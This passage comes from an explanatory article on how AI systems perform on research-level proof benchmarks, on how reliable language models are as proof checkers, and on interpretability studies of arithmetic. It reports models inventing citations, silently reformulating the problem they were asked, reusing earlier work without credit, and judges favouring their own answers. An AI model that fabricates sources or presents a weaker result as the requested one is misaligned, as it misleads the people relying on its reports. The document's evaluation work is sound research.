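Companies and amateurs did better with their own systems and methods. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models combined solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems, but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. His estimate doesn't give a solve rate for any one system. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and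 couldn't always tell how much a person had guided the model.

### The second round: thirty referees and four grades

For the June round, the organizers ran all the tests themselves and paid experts to grade the results. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. They registered in advance how novel and how hard they thought each argument was. An outside expert refereed each human proof.

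The contributors then tried the problems on several models under terms that kept the companies from retaining the data. The models included ChatGPT 5.5 at its highest effort setting, but not the Pro version. The organizers dropped two problems after models traced them to existing results. No model solved any of the remaining ten, so the final set is probably harder than a random sample of research lemmas.

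Each of the four systems had one attempt and up to 24 hours. Thirty referees, three per problem, met at Harvard for two days. They saw each solution under an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger, and two or three of them read each one. They chose among four grades:

- essentially flawless, where any complaints concern style
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair
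- reject, for a strategy with no clear way to save it

The first two grades count as a pass, so the score depends on where referees draw the line between minor and major revisions. The organizers counted revisions as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the fault without anyone reviewing the fix. A correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The totals below add up the verdicts and costs that Abouzaid and colleagues list.

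| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The systems submitted 39 solutions, of which 17 passed, for a pooled precision of 44%. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Software faults spoiled at least four of its calls, so its results may understate its ability.

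In at least four of the 19 rejected solutions, the system described its result as partial. If those count as abstentions, precision rises to 49%. The referees' summaries mention no such admission in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failures, perhaps because its prompt required a complete proof.

The UCLA harness produced passing solutions to the same five problems as plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The evidence in this round that a harness helps therefore comes only from ProofCouncil, which passed two problems that ChatGPT failed. One of them concerned a randomly driven heat equation. ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless. The average cost per passing solution was about $23 for ChatGPT, $531 for ProofCouncil and $960 for the UCLA harness.

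ProofCouncil's other extra pass shows how much judgement the grading takes. The problem is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and for most p = 2/k, apparently a new result, and gave counterexamples for almost every p above 1/3. It missed what the contributors considered their main idea, a link to a decades-old conjecture. The referees asked for minor revisions, though a different panel might have called this a partial solution.

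Accounts of the round differ on how many problems ProofCouncil solved. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives six, Scientific American gives six or seven because some verdicts were borderline, and First Proof's later comparison implies seven. The seventh is probably Problem 6, which ProofCouncil lost because of a technical fault. The organizers thought ProofCouncil could plausibly have solved it, since plain ChatGPT did, but the referees' verdicts support only six.

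### The third round: penalties for wrong proofs

In October, First Proof tested five systems on problems whose human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University and scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. Jiang and colleagues describe a correctness score that runs from −1 to 1. An unsubmitted problem scores zero, and a solution counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5.

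| System | Submitted | Correct | Solve rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

MerLean is an academic harness built on OpenAI's models, and Humanize runs on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Reviewers judged Humanize generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of the previous December. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 (roughly $5 per correct solution) and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888 (roughly $210). Humanize cost about $2,000, so a system built on an open model isn't necessarily cheap to run.

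Siege was the only system that abstained. It declined five problems and solved three of the other five, for a solve rate of 30% and a precision of 60%. Suppose for simplicity that a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined problem 0. Siege's total is then 3 − 2 = 1. If it had also submitted proofs for the five problems it declined, each with a 20% chance of being right, it could have expected one more correct proof and four more wrong ones. That would have raised its solve rate to 40% but lowered its precision to 40% and its total to −2. Under the June rules, which had no penalty for wrong proofs, submitting them would have raised its expected score.

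With these scores, submitting a proof raises the expected score whenever the proof has more than a 50% chance of being right, consistent with the general rule for when to guess. The actual scores were more finely graded. If a typical wrong proof scores −0.5, the threshold drops to one third, which is low for anyone who has to spend a day reading the proof.

The penalty didn't lead most systems to abstain. Humanize submitted ten proofs with major errors, and MerLean got six wrong. Siege did abstain, but only three of the five proofs it submitted (60%) were correct, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra, which attempted every problem. Abstaining helps only to the extent that a system can detect its own bad proofs.

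### Four kinds of error

After the February round, each question's author described what had gone wrong in the models' best attempts. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts these failures into four types: citation fabrication, premise smuggling, silent problem reformulation and local-to-global compatibility gaps.

The clearest example of an invented citation comes from the June round. Larry Guth of MIT asked for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced it immediately from an essentially equivalent theorem, which it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper exists but contains no such statement. In the February round, models had cited nonexistent lemmas in a well-known topology paper and, in one case, made up an entire paper.

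Some attempts at Martin Hairer's February question failed because of an unjustified premise. The question concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory over random fields in three-dimensional space. The task is to decide whether shifting every field by the same smooth function changes which events have probability zero, and it does. In some runs, the model assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure has the same probability-zero events as a simpler distribution, the free field. Its deductions from that premise were valid, but the answer was wrong. The corresponding claim is true in two dimensions, so it would sound familiar to a reader who half remembered the subject.

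Lauren Williams of Harvard asked for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states, whose long-run behaviour follows a given formula. The rules for the jumps could not use the polynomials in that formula, because that would make the problem trivial. The models changed the question without saying so. Their best solution used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that produces such a chain for any formula by building the formula into the rules. In other runs, the model replaced the polynomials with simpler related ones, for which Williams and two coauthors had already published an answer. Each altered problem has a correct solution, so a reader who checks only the argument, and not the problem it solves, might find no error.

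Some attempts at Paul Nelson's question contained a related mistake. The question asks for a single function W that works for every object in a certain family, but these attempts used a different W for each object. The difference is like that between "some number is larger than all others" and "every number has a larger one". Nelson notes that the models' answers sometimes included an acknowledgment that they had solved the weaker problem.

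The solutions to Mohammed Abouzaid's question contained the fourth type of error, in which local steps do not fit together. The question asks whether one can always smooth a certain kind of flat-faced surface in four-dimensional space. The two best solutions correctly smoothed the surface near each corner but failed to join the pieces. One relied on the false assumption that the neighbourhoods of the corners and of the edges can be disjoint, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. In the other, the work at the corners changed the surface near the edges, so the method for edges no longer applied. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap because neither solution addressed whether the separate choices were compatible, but he had to read carefully to find the exact step. Both arguments can be repaired, but only with long calculations that the human proof was designed to avoid.

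The classification helps describe errors, but it can't show how common each type is, because Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited only eight proofs, covering three of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than those First Proof tested, wrote all eight, and all were wrong. The audit found at least one unjustified premise in every proof. It didn't confirm any of the 22 references as invented, but six remained unresolved.

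To find such premises automatically, the researchers searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a model to judge each hit. All five premises that this method confirmed were real faults, but it missed every fault in four of the eight proofs. In those, the model that wrote the proof had typically applied a real theorem or technique where its conditions fail, without using any phrase that would signal the fault. The researchers checked the results against their own reading of the proofs, so these small numbers also depend on one team's judgement.

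They argue that letting models retrieve real papers would fix only invented citations, since an unjustified premise cites nothing. The June referee reports suggest that retrieval could do more for stronger systems. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro together had 13 solutions that failed. In six of them, by the referees' descriptions, a crucial step relied on an unjustified premise whose citation was invented or didn't support it. Checking that the cited work exists would not have exposed these faults. A person or program would have had to compare the theorem in the work with the claim.

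On the heat equation problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

### Missing credit and poor writing

A proof can be correct and still use someone else's work without acknowledgement. In June, the referees flagged missing or incorrect references in 23 of the 39 solutions. On the computability problem, three of the four systems found correct proofs, but the referees pointed out that two of these proofs closely resembled published work by Dan Turetsky and didn't cite it. The referees couldn't tell whether the systems had drawn on Turetsky's work or arrived at the same method independently, which they could have asked a human author.

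The problem about paper Möbius bands left less doubt. Richard Schwartz, who contributed it, had solved an older version after about four years of intermittent work, and expected a good graduate student who knew that proof to solve the new one fairly quickly. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's argument. The UCLA harness and ProofCouncil both reused labels from the original paper without citing it, although the UCLA harness cited two older works on the subject. One referee, whose paper was the uncited one, called this "pretty shocking".

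All three solutions passed, because under the June rules a correct proof could not fail for bad citations alone. That rule is reasonable if the test is meant to measure whether systems can find valid arguments. But a journal might well have rejected the solutions, so the pass rate is too high to be a good measure of publishable work. It is also a poor measure of originality. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

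In October, reviewers scored citations separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, although seven of the solutions were correct. ProofCouncil's citations were adequate in seven solutions. First Proof describes this as a substantial improvement on earlier rounds, although the criteria differed between rounds.

Exposition remained weak. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for it, even though nine of the ten were correct. Complaints in the June reports included a solution that explained why (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1, another that used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the lack of figures in any solution to the two most geometric problems. The habit of spelling out routine parts and skimping on the hardest step can also make errors harder to catch, because a referee may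 trust the next sentence after reading three pages of careful algebra.

### What ten problems can show

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems. If the problems are independent draws from a large population, a 95% confidence interval for its true solve rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The result therefore rules out a solve rate near zero on problems of this kind, but it is consistent with rates of both 50% and 90%.

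Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, because all of them attempted the same ten problems. ProofCouncil got nine right and Humanize none. If the two were equally good, the chance that ProofCouncil would be the one to solve all nine problems that only one of them solved is 1 in 512. The difference between ProofCouncil's nine and GPT-6 Astra's seven is much less certain. Even if ProofCouncil solved everything Astra did and two more, the chance of both extra problems going to ProofCouncil would be 1 in 4 if the systems were equally good. It is still more likely than not that a good harness beats its base model, since ProofCouncil also came out ahead in June.

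OpenAI's plain model solved five of ten problems in June and seven of ten in October. With a constant solve rate of 60%, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 problems, so chance alone could easily produce a gain of two. The problems, length limit and scoring had also changed. Other evidence clearly shows that the models improved in those months, but these two scores alone would not be enough to establish it.

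A larger sample of the same kind would still not measure performance on research in general. Every First Proof problem has a precise statement from its author and a known answer with a fairly short proof. Open problems come with none of these guarantees. But the preliminary tests also removed problems that models could settle by looking them up, and models could settle many everyday lemmas that way. The solve rate on a mathematician's actual questions could therefore be higher or lower than 70%, depending on the mathematician.

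Each system also had only one attempt per problem, and results vary between runs. On Kileel's question in February, some runs produced an essentially correct proof, while others produced the claim that the required polynomials don't exist. Measuring a solve rate near 70% to within ten points would take about 80 problems. With three referees per problem, grading a single attempt by each system would take 240 experts, or 30 experts meeting eight times.

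## Language models as checkers of proofs

Models now write proofs much faster than experts can read them, which is a problem outside research too. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 graders with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking just over 1,300 model-written proofs of university exercises, or about 45 minutes per proof. Harnesses and some proof tests already use models as checkers, so it matters how often those checkers are wrong.

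### Verdicts, first errors and grades

The earlier argument derived the six divisors of 12 = 3 × 4 from a false rule about products. A checker that judges the whole proof only has to answer "invalid". One that looks for the first error has to identify the false rule. One that grades against a rubric has to decide how much credit the rest deserves, perhaps two points out of seven for correctly counting the divisors of 3 and 4.

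Verdicts are the easiest of these to score, but also the easiest to get right by luck. If half the proofs in a test are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is right half the time. The share of correct proofs a checker accepts and the share of wrong proofs it accepts together describe it better than its overall accuracy.

### How lenient the judges are

QEDBench has 272 problems in ten subjects, at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Five models wrote solutions, and seven models graded them on the same 0-to-1 scale that the human experts used. A score of 0.9 or more is a pass, meaning the proof is complete with at most a small oversight.

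| Judge | Passed, of all proofs | Passed, of proofs the experts failed | Failed, of proofs the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the others in their rows. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because the bad proofs it passed partly offset the good proofs it rejected. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, still passed more than a third of the bad proofs.

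Score inflation is the amount by which a judge's average score exceeds the experts'. It reached 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, and in combinatorics it reached 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 below, apparently because both models marked proofs down for skipping steps in routine contour integrals.

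The models that wrote the proofs also did badly in parts of discrete mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations, but only 27.3% in combinatorics and 15.8% in graph theory. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest solver, passed 86.4% of problems overall, 72.7% in combinatorics and 89.5% in graph theory, so discrete problems aren't uniformly hard for models. The samples are small, with 19 problems in graph theory and probably 11 in combinatorics, since every combinatorics percentage is a multiple of one eleventh.

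Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges give high scores to combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous. The inflation probably also has a simpler cause, which is that a judge can't raise a score that is already perfect. A judge that is equally lenient in every subject will therefore show the most inflation in the subjects where most proofs fail.

Newer models are not clearly better judges of proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, each with an expert's analysis of its errors. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 78.9% of the correct proofs and 26.7% of the wrong ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the correct proofs and 62.1% of the wrong ones. A model's ability to write proofs poorly predicted its ability to check them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59.0% of a separate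 set of undergraduate problems and GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model, solved only 20.5%, but they accepted nearly the same share of wrong proofs.

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but its explanation agreed well enough with the expert's for only 55.1%. In the other rejections, its report would have led a user to look in the wrong place or find only part of the fault.

### How much an acceptance is worth

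Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and receives 1,000 proofs of which 300 are correct. It accepts 270 of the correct proofs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are correct, which is plausible for hard problems, the same checker accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted proofs are correct.

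The calculation is simplest in odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by

(share of correct proofs accepted) / (share of wrong proofs accepted),

which is 9 for this checker. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. With the rates that Kong and colleagues measured, the factor is about 3 for GPT-5.5 and only about 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Checker | Accepts, of correct proofs | Accepts, of wrong proofs | Precision if 30% of proofs are correct | Precision if 5% are correct |
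|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 79% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 53% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 44% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 40% | 8% |

These measured rates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed. But the base rate affects any checker's precision, so a precision figure from one set of proofs doesn't carry over to another. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level lemmas, expert mathematicians agreed with between 67% and 83% of a model judge's acceptances. They read only 44 proofs, and the figure would be lower on a batch with a smaller share of correct proofs.

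A checker can save a lot of reading even when few proofs are correct. In the batch of 1,000 proofs with 50 correct ones, the hypothetical checker leaves a human reader 140 proofs and wrongly rejects five correct ones. A lenient judge's rejections are also more useful than its acceptances. If 30% of proofs are correct, only about 4% of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 rejects are correct, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5.

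Requiring several judges to agree makes acceptance stricter. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used three cheap open models together to judge 1,000 olympiad proofs. Accepting a proof only when all three passed it gave the highest precision, 85.5%, while a majority vote accepted the largest share of the correct proofs, 91.2%. Kong and colleagues likewise accept a proof only if their specially trained checker passes it eight times out of eight.

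### Grading against a rubric

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error so that the solution would lose particular points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. They compared graders using quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when grades are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It weights disagreements by the square of the difference between grades, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference.

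Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the official solution and marking scheme in its prompt. Without them, the best model score was 0.53, which is the more relevant figure for research, where neither document exists. The experts were an imperfect standard, since they gave the same grade only 58% of the time, though their grades were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

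Models also differed in whether they graded too high or too low. After a majority vote over 16 attempts with the same prompt, Kimi K2.5 graded 2.15 points too high on average and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.62 points too low. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model argue for every grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how well each argument held up. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs an official solution to compare each argument with.

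More detailed instructions may not help much. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, with instructions to penalize advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation between its grades and the human grades fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The humans had used the more permissive rubric, so the correlation would probably have fallen further if the model had really followed the stricter one.

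### Finding the first error

Experts can disagree about whether a gap in a prose proof is an error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided this problem by using their simple logical notation, in which a program can find the first faulty step. They gave 24 models 300 short proofs, half of them wrong. For each wrong proof, a model had to identify the first faulty line and the kind of error it contained.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 94% on the full task and 97% on the verdict alone. OpenAI's o3 scored 82% and 92%. GPT-4o scored 23% and 51%, so its verdicts were no better than random guessing. Some of the weaker models mostly gave one verdict. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, and Llama 3.1 accepted 84% of them. The leading models did well on these short proofs but struggled on a harder version with hundreds of lines and more deeply nested assumptions.

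In the test, some models wrote a correct proof and then rejected it when asked to check it. Others wrote invalid steps but identified them as invalid when shown them in isolation. The models were also inconsistent within the checking task. Although the prompt explained that A and not-A are complements of each other in either order, GPT-5.2 rejected some valid steps because of the order of the two formulas and accepted the same pattern elsewhere.

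Arkoudas and Batzoglou found no compelling evidence that models favour their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own proofs correctly and 89% of o3's. o3 accepted its own wrong proofs 33 percentage points more often than Gemini's wrong proofs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.066), so the question remains open.

Error reports sometimes showed signs of being false alarms. DeepSeek-V3's reports averaged 424 characters when it wrongly rejected a proof and 281 when it had found a real error. Grok 4 wrote one page-long report that concluded the proof was correct after all.

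### Splitting a proof into small obligations

A numbered step in an ordinary proof may contain a substitution, a new claim and a change of goal, any of which can be wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe a system that separates these moves and tests the doubtful ones with Lean. It works as follows:

1. A model splits each step into small moves. For each one, it records what the proof has established and what remains to prove, both before and after the move.
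2. The model rates how suspicious each move looks. The system selects the earliest suspicious move and a few before it, on average about five of a proof's sixteen.
3. The model turns each selected move into one or more obligations, which are statements that must be true for the move to be valid. If the proof considers odd and even m separately, one obligation is that these cases cover everything.
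4. The model translates the obligation into Lean and compares the translation with the original. If they match well enough, the system spends up to ten minutes trying to prove or refute the Lean statement. Purely numerical claims go to a calculator program instead.
5. The system reports the earliest numbered step with reliable evidence against it. If it finds no such evidence, the model weighs all the results and decides. A failed proof search counts as inconclusive, because it may only mean that the search was too weak.

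Splitting a proof into small obligations matters because Lean could otherwise prove a conclusion without checking the steps that lead to it. Suppose a proof derives b from a, and then c from b. If Lean proves directly that c follows from a, an error in either derivation goes unnoticed. When Wang and colleagues removed the splitting and tested whole steps, accuracy fell to 60.86%, well below that of a model that only read the proof.

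A test on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory compared the full FaithSieve system with direct judging, using GPT-5.4 for both. An answer counted as right if it identified the first faulty step or accepted a valid proof. FaithSieve scored 81.43% and direct judging 72.29%. On 200 university-level proofs, the scores were 84.5% and 75.0%.

FaithSieve's improvement in olympiad verdicts comes entirely from rejecting fewer correct proofs. Direct judging rejected 33 of the 153 correct proofs, while FaithSieve rejected 14. Each accepted 8 of the 197 wrong ones. FaithSieve's rejections are therefore more reliable than those from direct judging, but its acceptances are only slightly more reliable. GPT-4o wrote all the proofs, and its mistakes are probably easier to find than those of a 2026 model. This may explain why direct judging missed only 4% of the wrong proofs.

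The weakest part of the system is its comparison of the Lean statement with the original claim. A human audit of 135 translations found 20 that had changed the meaning, and the system had accepted 13 of them. Some of the altered statements had become trivially true. The comparison still helped, since accuracy fell to 70.86% without it.

FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens as a single direct judgement. Using more tokens on repeated judgements wouldn't have achieved the same result. On the university proofs, a vote of five judgements raised GPT-5.4's score only from 75.0% to 76.0%. In a test with a smaller model, a vote of 241 judgements did no better than a single judgement, and on 90 of 200 problems all 241 answers were identical.

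### Whether checking is easier than proving

Checking a formal proof is clearly easier than finding one, because checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, while finding the proof may require an enormous search. If this were also true of proofs written in prose, a weak model should be able to check a strong model's work. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, 2026) found some support for this on expert-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap is small given how much better large models are at solving such problems. Grayzel's cheap judges also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although all of them had a correct proof and a rubric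 to compare against.

Proofs written in prose have gaps, and deciding whether a gap can be filled is itself a small proving problem. Naik and colleagues found that judges often repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and passed the proof as if the argument had been there. One of their remedies uses this second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was not trivial.

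With at least one of 12 such prompts, the small model GPT-OSS-120B found the actual error in 137 of 140 wrong proofs. But individual prompts also raised false alarms on up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A compromise that accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 calls passed it raised one small model's balanced accuracy on a set of olympiad proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

The advantage of checking over proving seems to shrink as the mathematics gets harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy was 87.7% on these olympiad proofs but 71.5% on Kong and colleagues' university proofs, though part of the drop must be because Kong and colleagues chose contentious proofs.

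A model that checks its own work can also miss the same errors it missed when producing it. *QED* reports that using one model as both prover and verifier, even in separate calls, led it to accept flawed proofs more often, but gives no rate. The best controlled evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

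Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges showed almost no tendency to favor proofs from their own model family, scoring them between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher than expected. The comparison included correct proofs and covered different models from the same company, so it could miss a model's tendency to overlook its own particular errors. There is therefore still little direct evidence of how much it helps to have a different company's model check a proof.

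## What studies of the model's internals and written reasoning reveal

Checking a finished proof doesn't show how a model arrived at it. To find that out, researchers can study the numbers inside the network or read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Studies of the internals have explained fairly well how several models add small numbers, but nobody has explained comparably well how a model produces a research-level proof. Written reasoning is available for problems of any length, but it can omit or misdescribe what led to the answer.

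### Methods for studying the internals

At each layer, a transformer represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, uses 4,096 per position. Researchers can record them all, but people can't interpret the raw numbers directly.

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict something from a model's activations. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on Meta's 32-layer Llama 3 8B to predict the answers to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The probes worked well only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards, so the model apparently computes the answer in the second half of the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

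To test whether a component affects a model's answer, researchers interfere with the computation. Ablation removes the component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Activation patching copies the component's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If copying them from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" makes 38 more probable and 158 less probable, the component affects the answer.

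Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of a model using a much larger set of units, called features. A feature more often responds to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they traced how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output. Because the trace describes the second network, they checked it by suppressing features in the original model and observing how the output changed.

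### Modular addition in a small network

The most complete explanation concerns a tiny network, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

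By then it had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding b means rotating by b. It does this at five different speeds, given by k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

1. For each k, the network looks up the sine and cosine of 2πka/113 and of 2πkb/113.
2. It combines them using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching identity for the sine. This gives the position of a + b on each circle.
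3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each k and adds the five results. If c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so the right answer gets the highest total.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With all five circles weighted equally, the same candidate scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

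Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A formula with only these five cosines also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

Other networks can learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the architecture or training settings changed the number of frequencies or produced a different mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses why training produces these periodic patterns in two-layer networks. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports full verification of a small transformer that adds ordinary n-digit numbers, so a complete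 account is possible when a network is small and does only one thing.

### Addition in general-purpose models

GPT-J gets 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, although nobody trained it specifically to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is even, and the line gives its rough size.

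Nine numbers describe a point on this helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the original activations for the first number into a run on a different sum, the output score of the right answer rose by 8.34. Patching in only the nine-number description raised it by 7.21, while patching in nine principal components, a standard statistical summary, raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than principal components on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

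In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the equals sign. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the model combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but say this may be only one of several methods working together.

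Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for arithmetic, and that each typically followed a simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the most probable answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule.

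Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The models still answered many of these sums correctly, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. On average, the sums Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

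### Working through 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied Anthropic's tracing method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They found that two sets of features work in parallel when the model adds 36 and 59.

One set of features estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds into another for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which supports answers near 92. The other set works out the last digit. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for 6 + 9, which supports answers ending in 5.

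Neither set is enough alone, because the rough estimate can't distinguish 92 from 95 and the last digit fits 85, 95 and 105 equally well. Of these three, 95 is closest to the estimate of 92, so the combined support favours it. The model never has to carry a 1, because the rough estimate already includes the effect. This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, so a model using this method should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

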